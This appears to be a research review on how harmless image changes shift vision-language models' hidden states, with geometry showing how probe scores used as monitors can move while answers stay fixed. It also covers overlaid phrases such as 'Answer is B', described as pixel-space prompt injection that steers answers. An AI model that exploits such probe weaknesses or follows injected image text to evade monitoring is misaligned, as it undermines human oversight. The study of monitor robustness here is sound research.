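# Same answer, different internal representations: how harmless input changes move the hidden states of multimodal models, and what that means for probes

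## What is being claimed, and the ideas needed to test it

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and some text, usually a question, and answers in text. To produce the answer, it computes thousands of intermediate vectors. Researchers read these vectors to learn what information a model holds about its input, and to build monitors that flag requests that look harmful or statements that look false. Both uses assume that inputs with the same meaning produce similar vectors, but two inputs can get the same answer without producing similar vectors.

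*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested how Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model with public weights, responds when a photograph is shifted sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, with the strip that leaves one edge re-entering at the other. On multiple-choice questions from the benchmark SEED-Bench, the model chose the same option for about 94% of the shifted copies, but the hidden-state vector at the end of the prompt changed direction. When the prompt did not list the answer options, the average cosine similarity between the original and shifted versions was 0.989, which corresponds to an angle of about 8.5 degrees. This average includes copies whose answer changed, though the great majority kept their answer. The angle alone cannot show whether the change is large, because that depends on what the rest of the model does with it.

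### The path from image to answer

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common design as a vision encoder joined to a language model by a connector. The vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector. The connector, often only a few layers deep, converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the image and text as a single sequence of tokens (items such as an image patch or a fragment of a word). It passes the sequence through a stack of layers and assigns a probability to every possible next token.

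Shifting an image slightly affects the model's computation from the first step. The patch grid stays fixed while the image moves, so an edge that was inside one patch may now span two. This changes the patch vectors, and therefore the input to every later step.

A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, write a language model with L layers as a chain of functions:

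f = f_head ∘ f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1 ∘ f_emb

Here f_emb turns tokens into vectors, each f_l is one layer, and f_head turns the last vector into scores over the vocabulary. The hidden state for token t at layer l is the vector that f_l outputs for that token. The same definition applies to VLMs, where some of the tokens are pieces of an image. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM studied in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (Yu and Lee, 2025), represents an image with 576 tokens and has 32 layers, so one image yields more than 18,000 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, not counting those for the question.

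Researchers therefore have to choose a readout position, and results from different positions are not interchangeable. Yu and Lee read the last token of the prompt, where the model has already combined image and question, at every layer. Wani and colleagues read only the final layer, but at five positions. Two of these are the last prompt token, with and without the answer options in the prompt. The other three are averages over the tokens of the answer. If the model freely words the same answer differently the second time, part of the measured difference in these averages comes from the wording. Wani and colleagues acknowledge this and base their conclusions about drift on the positions that free wording does not affect. Researchers can also examine the vision encoder's patch vectors, before a language model processes them.

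### Drift, flips and margins

A benign perturbation is a change to the input that leaves the correct answer the same and is not designed to mislead. A shift of a few pixels, a paraphrase and a typing error normally qualify. Two of the changes Wani and colleagues use fit this definition less well. They rotate images by 30 degrees, which they concede can alter the correct answer when the question concerns spatial relations. They also print phrases such as "Answer is B" across the picture, which is better classed as an attack because it is an attempt to steer the model.

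Representation drift is the distance between the hidden states for the original input x and the perturbed input x′, at the same layer and position. A common measure is the cosine distance:

drift(x, x′) = 1 − cos(h(x), h(x′))

Cosine distance responds only to a change of direction, while straight-line (L2) distance also registers a change of length. Both are hard to interpret without a reference distance. The usual reference is the control distance, which is the typical distance between the states of unrelated inputs. For the sideways shifts, Wani and colleagues found a drift of about 4% of the control distance at one of the answer positions. The same drift would be a larger percentage if the reference came from pairs of similar images, because their states would lie closer together than those of random pairs.

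The flip rate is the share of perturbed inputs for which the model's answer changes. In a multiple-choice test, the answer is the option with the highest log-probability, and the margin is the gap between that option and its closest rival. The margin can shrink a lot before the answer flips, so it shows changes that the flip rate misses. The flip rate also depends on whether one counts perturbed copies or original images. In the shift experiment, each image had eight shifted copies. About 6% of the copies changed the answer, but about 17% of the images had at least one copy that did.

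### What people conclude from probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while leaving the model itself untouched. They collect inputs with known labels, record a hidden state for each, and fit the classifier to predict the label. The usual kind is linear, with the score

s(h) = w · h + b

where the weight vector w is the probe direction. A common measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

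Researchers have drawn strong conclusions from this simple tool. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, combined probes with visualisations and causal experiments and concluded that sufficiently large language models linearly represent whether a statement is true. It is easy to go from there to saying that a model "knows" a statement is false even while repeating it. Yu and Lee trained probes to identify dog breeds from the hidden states of VLMs. When such a probe works, people may conclude that the model "sees" the breed, even though it was only asked whether the picture contained an animal. A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests suggests that the model "recognises" harmful intent, and a developer may want to run the probe as a monitor.

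All of these conclusions concern the content of the input. A false statement stays false after a typing error, and rewording a harmful request doesn't make it less harmful. If the probe's score depends on the wording, the probe has at least partly learned something that was only correlated with the content in the training examples. A high AUC on test examples phrased like the training examples cannot rule this out.

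There are two ways to check, and they measure different things. A frozen probe is trained only on original inputs and then tested on perturbed ones, while a retrained probe is both trained and tested on perturbed inputs. Yu and Lee use a frozen probe. They train it on a single fixed question, whether the image shows an animal, and then test it on rewordings such as "picture" for "image", keeping only the cases in which the model still gives the expected answer.

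If a frozen probe fails, the information may have disappeared from the hidden state, or it may still be there along a different direction. Retraining helps to tell these apart. If the retrained probe succeeds, the information survived and only its direction changed. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), who gave their models only text as input, argue that a frozen probe tests how useful the probe is, not how generally the model can apply its knowledge. They therefore retrain, and they take a poor result as evidence that the model's own representation of truth is fragile. That inference is reasonable, but a poor result could also mean that this type of classifier, with this amount of data, missed something a better one would find. For monitoring, the frozen result matters most, because nobody retrains a monitor in use for each new phrasing.

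### Robustness tests have mostly compared answers

Most work on the robustness of VLMs does not look at hidden states. For example, *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, CVPR 2025) tests 22 VLMs with 11 variations of the prompt on seven multiple-choice datasets. Only six of the variations are benign perturbations, meaning that they keep the correct answer the same. They turn the question into an instruction, shorten it or lengthen it, or they blur, brighten or rotate the image. The other five change the correct answer, for example by replacing "longer" with "shorter" or by swapping the two images being compared.

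PARC scores each model on accuracy, on consistency (do the answers to two versions agree as they should?) and on certainty, which reflects how many options remain plausible given the model's output probabilities. A reliability score combines two of these:

reliability = (2 × accuracy − 1) × certainty

It runs from −1 for a model that is confidently wrong to 1 for one that is confidently right. The scores are then rescaled so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. Across the 22 models, average rescaled consistency under the benign variations ranged from 0.63 for longer wording and brighter images to 0.79 for blur. On a dataset of two-option depth comparisons, longer wording lowered consistency to 0.49, meaning that roughly one answer in four changed. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family, but Wani and colleagues found no such benefit of size when they tested other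 models and perturbations.

Comparing answers one by one reveals changes that comparing accuracy can miss. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four VLMs that answer questions about tissue slides. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8 to 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy, because the newly wrong answers and the newly right ones roughly cancelled out. *PSF-Med* (2026) measured how often paraphrasing changed the answers of medical VLMs and found that the type of paraphrase made more difference than the choice between most of the models.

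Still, each of these scores is based on the model's output. A model could be perfectly consistent in PARC even if its hidden states moved a great deal between versions of the prompt.

### From language models to images

Wani and colleagues took up this gap in February 2026 and named the phenomenon "representation drift". They write that it is already known in language models, where hidden states can differ substantially under meaning-preserving changes even when the output stays the same. The three papers they cite support this only loosely. All three study stability in some sense, but none of the experiments measures how far the hidden state moves when an input is reworded. Wang and colleagues compare the paths that hidden states take through the layers when a model answers correctly and when it answers incorrectly. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence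 by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, leave the input unchanged and push the final hidden state in the direction that makes the model's chosen token less likely, in order to predict whether the answer is correct. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, keep the wording of their statements fixed. They relabel fictional or invented statements as true, retrain truth probes, and count how many actually true statements the new probe no longer classifies as true.

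Haller and colleagues come closer. They add typos, reorder words and translate statements into French and Spanish, then check whether true and false statements remain separable. Their list of supposedly meaning-preserving changes also includes negation, which reverses the truth of a statement. They measure separability rather than distance, and they use no images.

The measurements by Wani and colleagues therefore have to be judged largely on their own. They cover eight models from three families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Since all hidden states come from the last layer of the language model, the data cannot show whether the drift starts in the vision encoder, the connector or an earlier layer of the language model. Wani and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic, not mechanistic.

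### Three questions to keep apart

The phrase "same answer, different representations" invites a quick slide from one claim to another, and three questions need separate answers.

Measuring whether the hidden state moves requires a readout position, a distance and a control distance, and the result holds only for that position.

Drift alone does not show whether the movement affects the answer, because many different hidden states lead to the same option. Margins give some indication, and interventions give a better one. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses activation patching, an intervention that replaces hidden states from one run with those from another to test whether the answer changes accordingly. Evidence connecting hidden states with behaviour is scarce. Dies and colleagues observe that studies of probes rarely test whether what they find predicts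 stable behaviour, while robustness studies typically leave out the hidden states.

Does the movement affect a probe? For a frozen linear probe the change in score is exactly

s(h′) − s(h) = w · (h′ − h)

so only movement along the probe direction counts. A hidden state can travel far at right angles to w and leave the score untouched. If the original state lay close to the probe's threshold, a very small step along w is enough to reverse the verdict, and this can happen whether or not the model's own answer changes.

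## Geometry: why an unchanged answer does not fix the hidden state

When a model's answer is a single token read from its last layer, the answer depends on the displacement of the hidden state in almost the same way as a linear probe's score does. Comparing the two shows how much the hidden state can vary without changing the answer.

### The condition for an unchanged answer

Suppose a VLM must choose among options that are single tokens, such as the letters A to D. The model's last step, the unembedding, has one weight vector per token, and the score of option o is

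s_o(h) = w_o · h

where h is the hidden state of the last prompt token. To get log-probabilities, the model subtracts the same number from every score, so a difference between two scores is also a difference between two log-probabilities. Write o* for the option with the highest score and g_o = s_o*(h) − s_o(h) for its lead over a rival o. The smallest of these leads is the margin.

A perturbation of the input moves the state from h to h + δ, and the lead over o becomes g_o + (w_o* − w_o) · δ. The answer therefore survives exactly when

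(w_o* − w_o) · δ > −g_o for every rival o.

With four options, the chosen answer has three rivals, and the three difference vectors span at most three dimensions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the small open VLM used in *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026), has hidden states with 2,048 dimensions. The state can therefore move any distance in at least 2,045 independent directions without changing any of the answer's leads over its rivals. It can also move within the remaining dimensions without changing the answer, as long as every lead stays positive.

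Let p be the direction of a probe, so that a displacement δ changes the probe's score by p · δ. Unless p is a weighted sum of the three difference vectors, some displacement reverses the probe's prediction and leaves every lead unchanged. Conversely, if p is not parallel to a rival's difference vector, some displacement lifts that rival above o*, and so changes the answer, without changing the probe's score. The direction of a probe that predicts the answer letter is probably close to the difference vectors, but there is no obvious reason why the direction of a probe for harmful intent should be.

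The algebra shows that such displacements exist, but only experiments can show whether shifting an image or rewording a question produces them. Still, drift without a change of answer is unsurprising. If δ pointed in a random direction in 2,048 dimensions, the three directions that decide the answer would on average account for about 0.15% of its squared length, and a single probe direction would account for about 0.05%. Real perturbations don't move the state at random, but drift would have to be very large, or aligned with the relevant directions, to change either the answer or the probe's prediction.

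### A worked example

In a small example, the hidden state has three numbers, h = (3, 1, 2), and the two options have w_A = (1, 0, 0) and w_B = (0, 1, 0). A probe has p = (0, 0, 1) and a threshold of zero. The model answers A with a margin of 2, and the probe's score is also 2. The table shows what happens when the state moves.

| State | Cosine with h | L2 distance from h | Answer | Score of A minus score of B | Probe score |
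|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2), the original | 1 | 0 | A | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 1, −2) | 0.43 | 4.00 | A | 2 | −2 |
| (1.9, 2.1, 2) | 0.91 | 1.56 | B | −0.2 | 2 |
| (6, 2, 4) | 1 | 3.74 | A | 4 | 4 |

Moving to (3, 1, −2) turns the state by about 65 degrees and reverses the probe's output, but the answer and its margin stay the same. Moving to (1.9, 2.1, 2) covers less than half that distance and turns the state by only about 25 degrees, but it changes the answer because (w_A − w_B) · δ = −2.2, a drop larger than the margin of 2. The probe's score stays the same. Doubling every coordinate, as in the last row, doubles the margin and the probe's score but leaves the cosine at 1.

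### Where the condition is only approximate

Real models depart from this picture in three ways. First, they normalise the state between the last layer and the unembedding. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, describes this step for text-only models, which divide the state by its overall scale and multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. Xu makes the readout linear by folding the weights into the unembedding and holding the scale at its value for the unchanged input.

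In reality the scale changes with the state, but dividing all scores by the same positive number cannot change their order. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes how the final normalisation shrinks everything uniformly when the state is longer, which spreads the probabilities more evenly but preserves the ranking of tokens. The condition therefore still determines which option scores highest, though the margin can grow or shrink. (Some normalisations also add a constant to each coordinate, and then even the ranking can depend slightly on the scale.) In the example, the move to (3, 1, −2) keeps the length of the state, so the margin would stay the same after normalisation too. Doubling every coordinate would not change the output.

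Wani and colleagues score the full text of each option by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. If options are longer than one token, a condition on one hidden state is then at best an approximation, because the state at the last prompt token determines only the first token's log-probability. The model predicts each later token from a new state, which also depends on the option's earlier tokens. For these later tokens, the number that turns scores into log-probabilities also differs between options, so it no longer cancels when options are compared, and the scores of the whole vocabulary matter.

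The condition also doesn't hold as stated at earlier layers. Later layers are nonlinear and can turn a displacement that was irrelevant to the answer into one that decides it. For very small displacements, we can replace each difference vector with the gradient of the corresponding lead. Four options still give at most three directions, but these directions vary from input to input. Tokens other than the last prompt token also matter at an earlier layer, because a change to the image moves the states of hundreds of tokens at once and later layers mix them.

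### Small movements that matter and large ones that do not

An unchanged multiple-choice answer constrains a model's last hidden state far less than an unchanged output distribution does. GPT-2, an early language model, turns a state of 768 numbers into scores for 50,257 tokens, so an unchanged set of scores fixes the state in nearly every direction. According to *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), only about a dozen directions in GPT-2 have almost no effect on the scores.

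*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) points out that the directions with little effect can still make up a good part of the state's length, so a large L2 distance could come mostly from movement along them. Xu's results are evidence against ignoring these directions when measuring drift.

Xu ranked the directions of the final hidden state by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. In ten text-only models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, Xu replaced the state's component along the weakest 5% of directions with its average over other documents, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. These replacements moved the scores less than the random changes did, but on average they changed the predicted distribution and the loss on the actual next token several times as much.

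The explanation lies in how one adds up the changes. Let Δ_t be the change in the score of token t, p_t its probability, and V the size of the vocabulary. Xu compares two sums over pairs of tokens:

D = (1/V) Σ (Δ_t − Δ_u)²

2F = Σ p_t p_u (Δ_t − Δ_u)²

D is the squared distance that the scores move, after removing any shift common to all tokens. F approximates the change in the predicted distribution when the movement is small. D includes changes in the score differences between all pairs of tokens, and nearly all of those pairs involve tokens that the model would never produce, whereas F depends almost entirely on the few plausible candidates. If "cup" and "glass" are equally likely, a small change in the difference between their scores decides which word the model produces but adds little to D. Xu found that the weakest directions carry a large share of the difference between the two leading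 candidates.

This average effect was uneven across documents. The prediction changed more than it did under the random changes in only 47 to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. The result held when Xu recomputed the normalisation after each change, so it does not depend on holding the scale fixed. None of the studies discussed here includes a comparable test on VLMs, but the reasoning applies to any model with the same kind of output. Multiple-choice questions are an extreme case, because the answer depends only on the differences between a few named tokens.

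### Cosine, distance and angle

Let R and R′ be the lengths of the original and the perturbed state, and θ the angle between them. Their L2 distance follows from

‖h′ − h‖² = (R′ − R)² + 4RR′ sin²(θ/2)

If the hidden state keeps its length R and turns by an angle θ, it moves an L2 distance of 2R sin(θ/2). The score of a linear probe with weight vector p can change by at most the length of p times the L2 distance the state moves. The change reaches this limit only if the state moves exactly along p, as it does from (3, 1, 2) to (3, 1, −2).

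For vectors of length one, cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, equals half the squared L2 distance, which is roughly θ²/2 for small angles in radians (Bouhsine, 2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*). Tripling a small angle therefore multiplies the cosine distance by about nine. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, recommend reporting degrees for this reason. They studied typing errors in text prompts, where the length of the state hardly changed and the chord (the L2 distance between the two states) was a good guide to how far a probe's score could move. A 30-degree turn has about three times the chord of a 10-degree turn, but this is hard to see from their cosines, 0.866 and 0.985.

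The choice of measure also affects the headline figures for VLMs. Wani and colleagues report that shifting an image sideways moves the hidden state by about 4% of the control distance, the distance between unrelated images. That figure is a ratio of cosine distances. At the same readout position, their L2 distances are 64 for the shifted copies and 584 for unrelated images, a ratio of 11%. Converting the two average cosine distances into angles gives about 8 and 40 degrees, a ratio of about 20%. This overstates the typical turn, because cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle and a few copies with large drift therefore raise the average disproportionately. The L2 figure is the most useful of the three for judging how far a probe's score could move.

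### Why a cosine of 0.99 needs a control

Hidden states tend to point in similar directions, so even unrelated ones can have a high cosine, and a cosine of 0.99 does not necessarily mean that two states are almost identical. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the cosine between randomly chosen words in three language models. In GPT-2, it averaged about 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last layer, whereas it would be close to zero if hidden states pointed in random directions.

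A large component shared by all states is enough to produce this. Suppose every state is the sum of a common vector of length 10 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. If the individual parts of two states are at right angles to each other, the states have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.99. If the individual parts are exact opposites, the cosine is still 0.98. The common vector adds the same constant to every score of a linear probe, and the probe's bias term can absorb that constant. The probe's score could therefore go from its highest value to its lowest while the cosine between the two states stayed at 0.98.

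Ethayarajh corrects for this by computing the average cosine between random words in each layer and subtracting it from the measured cosine. The adjustment can reverse a conclusion. For example, two occurrences of a word with a cosine of 0.95 are very similar if random words average 0, but unusually dissimilar if random words average 0.99.

The common component may also be concentrated in very few coordinates. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) broke the cosine down by coordinate in four text-only models whose hidden states have 768 coordinates. In two layers of one of them, XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. Such coordinates also affected which pairs looked similar. When they removed the three most influential coordinates from GPT-2's last layer, the cosines between the remaining parts explained only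 23% of the variance in the original cosines. They also set individual coordinates to zero, measured how much the model's predictions changed, and found that the coordinates that dominated the cosine did not dominate the predictions.

Their remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Afterwards the cosines agreed better with human judgments of word similarity. Subtracting the mean probably does more than the division to reduce high average cosines. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) reports that training a model to lower the average cosine between random pairs of states shifted the mean of the states but did not spread them more evenly.

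These studies used old, text-only models, so their exact figures are a poor guide to current VLMs, but the basic problem remains. In Qwen3-VL-2B, Wani and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.77 between unrelated images at one of the answer positions. A control measured at one position also cannot be used for another. In Gemma-3-4B, a VLM from Google, the control distance was 0.229 when the prompt showed the answer options and 0.394 when it did not.

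Wani and colleagues also compare drift with its control through Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

Cohen's d = (mean drift − mean control distance) / pooled standard deviation

A large negative Cohen's d means that perturbed copies stay much closer to the original than unrelated images do, relative to how scattered the distances are. It is a fair measure of whether the two distributions overlap, but the ratio of drift to control distance is a better measure of how far the state moved. For sideways shifts, Gemma-3-4B drifted by about 10% of its control distance, against 4% for Qwen3-VL-2B. Gemma still had the more negative d (−8.09, against −3.88) because its distances were less scattered. Working backwards from the published figures, its pooled standard deviation was about 0.025, compared with 0.056 for Qwen.

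### Angles also depend on the coordinates

Even with a control distance, the output distribution does not determine the angles between hidden states. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one can multiply all last-layer states by an invertible matrix and apply the matching inverse to the token vectors without changing the output distribution. The multiplication can still change the angles between states.

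In the worked example, suppose we multiply the third coordinate of every state by 10 and divide the third coordinate of p by 10. The scores of the two options don't depend on this coordinate, so they stay the same. The probe scores also stay the same, because the two changes cancel. But the move that reverses the probe now turns the state by 162 degrees instead of 65, and the move that changes the answer has a cosine of 0.997 instead of 0.91.

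Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) analysed simple linear models of the kind used to recommend products. With one common training objective, they could rescale the embedding dimensions freely without changing any prediction, and one such rescaling made the cosine between any two different products exactly zero. With another objective, the cosines were unique. They proved this only for linear models, but they expect similar or worse problems in deep networks. Bouhsine blames the training, not the cosine, and argues that the freedom to rescale disappears if a model normalises its vectors during training, as the image-and-text model CLIP does. But Bouhsine accepts the criticism for deep networks and for vectors normalised only after training, which includes measurements of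 drift inside a VLM's language model.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) propose a more precise rule in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If a quantity changes when we rewrite a model's parameters without changing what the model computes, that quantity belongs to the parameters and not to the model. Whether angles pass this test depends on where we measure them. Inside an attention layer, we can multiply the query vectors by any invertible matrix and compensate in the key vectors, so angles between queries have no fixed meaning. This rewriting does not change the running state that passes from layer to layer, where researchers usually read hidden states, so it gives no reason to reject angles there.

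Yao and colleagues show that a linear probe with a bias term keeps its scores under any invertible linear change of coordinates, plus a shift, if the probe is transformed along with the states. The margins between answer options are preserved in the same way. The angle of drift can change, which is a reason to trust it more for comparing perturbations within one model than for comparing models, and to report it alongside the changes in the margin and the probe's score.

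### Cosine and decodable content

The distance measures are useful for claims about probes only if similar states hold similar information. *Cosine Misleads* is relevant here, although its cosine does not measure drift. Zhang and colleagues studied latent visual reasoning, in which a VLM produces a few extra vectors between reading the image and answering. These vectors are trained to match an encoding of the relevant part of the image, and researchers in this area often treat a high cosine similarity to that target as a sign of quality.

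Zhang and colleagues trained five variants of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the same data for the same number of steps. Across the five, cosine with the target had a correlation of −0.94 with accuracy on V\*Bench, a visual search test with 191 questions. The two variants with the highest cosines, 0.777 and 0.769, answered 57% of the questions correctly, and the other three about 70%. The correlation therefore comes mainly from the gap between these two groups. Among the three better variants, accuracy rose slightly with the cosine.

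A comparison between two of the variants is more relevant to drift. Their cosines were almost equal, at 0.555 and 0.556. Zhang and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the letter of the correct answer from the extra vectors. The probes were right 32.5% of the time for one variant and 41.9% for the other. So two variants with almost the same cosine seem to differ in what a probe can decode from them.

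The evidence for this is weak, however. Each of the two accuracies has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. Always guessing A would have been right 37% of the time, not the 25% that Zhang and colleagues give as chance, because the four letters were not equally common. One probe scored below 37% and the other only a little above it, so neither set of vectors clearly contained much about the answer. Replacing the vectors with zeros, noisy versions or vectors from another question changed accuracy by about four points at most, which suggests that the models made little use of them.

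The geometric argument does not depend on this experiment. A given cosine with a fixed target is a single equation in 2,048 unknowns, and many states with different probe scores satisfy it. The experiment would need to add evidence that trained models produce such states, but five models with a weak probe signal cannot establish that. It also does not test perturbations, because Zhang and colleagues compared states only with a training target and not with the states for a shifted image or a reworded question.

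## Experiments that change the image

Wani and colleagues supply most of the direct evidence on how image changes move a VLM's hidden states. They studied eight models: four sizes of Qwen3-VL (2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters), two of LLaVA-OneVision (0.5 and 7 billion) and two of Gemma-3 (4 and 12 billion).

The questions come from three benchmarks. SEED-Bench has multiple-choice questions about scenes, objects, counts and spatial relations. MMMU covers several academic subjects. Some of its questions include more than one image, and all the images in a question get the same change. POPE has yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in the picture.

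The most detailed results are for Qwen3-VL-2B on about 3,500 SEED-Bench questions. Each image has 24 altered copies:

- eight sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels
- eight copies with a border added or cropped on all sides, again by 4 to 16 pixels
- one copy reduced to 90% of its size and enlarged again
- two copies reduced to 90% and padded with a plain background
- two rotations, by 30 degrees in either direction
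- three copies with a short phrase such as "Answer is B" printed on the picture

The control distance comes from 1,000 random pairs of unrelated images. All hidden states come from the last layer of the language model, at the five readout positions described earlier.

### How often the answer changes

Qwen3-VL-2B changed its answer for 6.2% of the shifted copies, 12.2% of the rotated ones and 19.2% of those with a printed phrase. For 37.6% of the images, at least one of the 24 copies changed the answer.

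The shifts barely changed accuracy, which was 61.7% on the original images and 61.4% on the shifted copies, because changes in opposite directions nearly offset each other. The model went from right to wrong on 694 copies and from wrong to right on 618. On about another 1.5% of the shifted copies, it switched from one wrong option to another.

The flips were concentrated in a minority of images. If every shifted copy had an independent 6.2% chance of changing the answer, about 40% of images would have at least one flip among their eight shifts, but only about 17% did. Presumably the model's margin was already small on most of these images.

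*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025), an independent study, found similar flip rates with almost the same set of changes, but it compared only answers. On SEED-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer for 8% of shifted copies, and 21% of images had at least one such flip. Two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, changed their answers for 8% and 7% of shifted copies on a sample of 560 images from another benchmark, NaturalBench. Unstable answers are therefore not limited to small open models, although all of these models are now old. The evidence on hidden states comes only from open models, because measuring drift requires access to the activations.

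### How far the hidden state moves

The next table compares flips with drift in Qwen3-VL-2B. The second column counts only answers that switched between right and wrong, so its figures are lower than the full flip rates.

| Change to the image | Answer switched between right and wrong | Drift as share of control (cosine distance) | Drift as share of control (L2 distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 4.7% | 4.1% | 11% |
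| Padding or cropping | 4.9% | 4.6% | 12% |
| Rescaling | 5.8% | 4.8% | 13% |
| Rescaling with padding | 5.9% | 5.7% | 16% |
| Rotation | 9.3% | 8.8% | 24% |
| Printed phrase | 15.0% | 77.7% | 83% |

Every change except the printed phrase left the hidden state much closer to the original than to the state for an unrelated image. Drift also varied widely around the averages. For sideways shifts, its standard deviation was 14.8% of the control distance, more than three times the mean. Since cosine distance cannot be negative, this implies that the hidden states of most copies moved very little and a few moved a long way.

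Changes that caused more drift also tended to cause more flips, but not in proportion. The printed phrase caused about 19 times as much cosine drift as a sideways shift, but only about three times as many flips.

### The overlay behind the largest figure

In the abstract of their first version, Wani and colleagues state that drift from text overlays approaches the distance between unrelated images, and that representations "move to regions typically occupied by unrelated inputs despite unchanged outputs". In the abstract of a later version, they limit the claim to the smallest model. They evidently mean Qwen3-VL-2B, the source of the 77.7% figure, although the smaller of the LLaVA-OneVision models has only 0.5 billion parameters.

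This overlay is closer to an attack than to a harmless change. Wani and colleagues describe it as "pixel-space prompt injection", which means hiding an instruction in the image for the model to read and follow. Rosenfeld and colleagues call overlays the least benign change in their study.

Their results also show that the content of the phrase matters. On NaturalBench questions whose correct answer was yes, accuracy was 73% without an overlay, 52% with an overlaid instruction to answer no, and 81% with one to answer yes. On questions with the options A and B, where neither yes nor no was an available answer, the same overlays changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. This difference suggests that the overlays did more than hide part of the picture.

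GPT-4o was especially susceptible to the overlays, which changed its answer for 34% of copies. At least one flip occurred for 92% of images. However, one of the phrases was an instruction to answer "I don't know", and each response that followed it counted as a flip.

Wani and colleagues included two controls that help separate the meaning of the phrase from its appearance. One prints random characters in the same place, and the other leaves an empty box there. The table shows drift for the two Gemma-3 models on MMMU, measured by cosine and given as a share of each model's control distance.

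| Change to the image | Gemma-3-4B: flips | Gemma-3-4B: drift | Gemma-3-12B: flips | Gemma-3-12B: drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase naming an answer | 20.2% | 9.0% | 31.8% | 12.7% |
| Random characters | 9.7% | 6.6% | 11.6% | 7.7% |
| Empty box | 5.3% | 4.3% | 6.5% | 4.6% |
| Rotation | 12.9% | 9.0% | 15.9% | 10.0% |
| Sideways shift | 7.9% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 6.5% |

In both models, the phrase that named an answer caused at least twice as many flips as random characters of similar length. It also caused more drift, though the gap was smaller. An empty box caused fewer flips and less drift than a sideways shift. These comparisons suggest that much of the overlay's effect comes from the model reading the words as a hint or an instruction, which would be expected to change the hidden state. In Gemma-3-4B, the phrase and the rotation caused the same average drift but clearly different flip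 rates, so average drift alone does not determine how often the answer changes.

### The readout position inflates the figure

The 77.7% also depends on where Wani and colleagues read the hidden state. The figure is an average over the tokens of the model's answer to a prompt that lists the options for reference but asks the model to answer in its own words. They highlight this position because its effects were the strongest and, in their view, the most interpretable. But it is also one of the positions where different wording adds to the measured drift, as explained earlier.

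The cosine drift of Qwen3-VL-2B at all five positions shows how much this choice matters:

| Readout position | Sideways shift | Rotation | Printed phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token, options not listed | 0.011 | 0.037 | 0.134 |
| Last prompt token, options listed | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Average over answer, options not listed | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.078 |
| Average over answer, options listed, model told to select one | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
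| Average over answer, options listed, model told to use its own words | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.180 |

The last two rows use the same images and options, and differ mainly in the instruction to the model. Telling the model to use its own words raised the drift for the printed phrase almost fivefold, from 0.037 to 0.180, but made little difference for shifts and rotations. The most likely explanation is that the printed phrase often changed what the model wrote when it was free to choose its words, perhaps to a letter instead of a description.

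At the last prompt token, the model had not yet written anything, so the wording of its answer could not affect the drift. The overlay still caused at least ten times as much drift there as a sideways shift, 0.134 without the options and 0.082 with them. The control distance of 0.228 was measured at the free-answer position, so we cannot use it to tell how close these values come to the distance between unrelated images at the last prompt token.

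Gemma-3 also did not show the largest figure, the 78% measured in Qwen3-VL-2B. At the same free-answer position on SEED-Bench, the overlay moved Gemma-3-4B's hidden states by 0.042, about 18% of the control distance of 0.229. The share was 21% for Gemma-3-12B. It rose to 32%, the highest in the 12B model's SEED-Bench tests, when the prompt did not list the options. Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B have almost identical control distances, so the gap between 78% and 18% comes from how far the overlay moved their hidden states.

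Even a drift of 100% would not show that a state had moved into a region that unrelated images occupy, because it could move just as far into a region where no ordinary image lies. This could plausibly happen with overlays, since the same few phrases appear on every picture and might push all the states in roughly the same direction. A more direct test would check whether the state for an altered image is closer to the states for other images than to the state for the original image.

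### Do the averages describe unchanged answers?

The averages in the drift tables seem to cover all altered copies, including those that changed the answer. The paper's title refers to inputs that get the same answer, but the table descriptions don't mention limiting the averages to those inputs.

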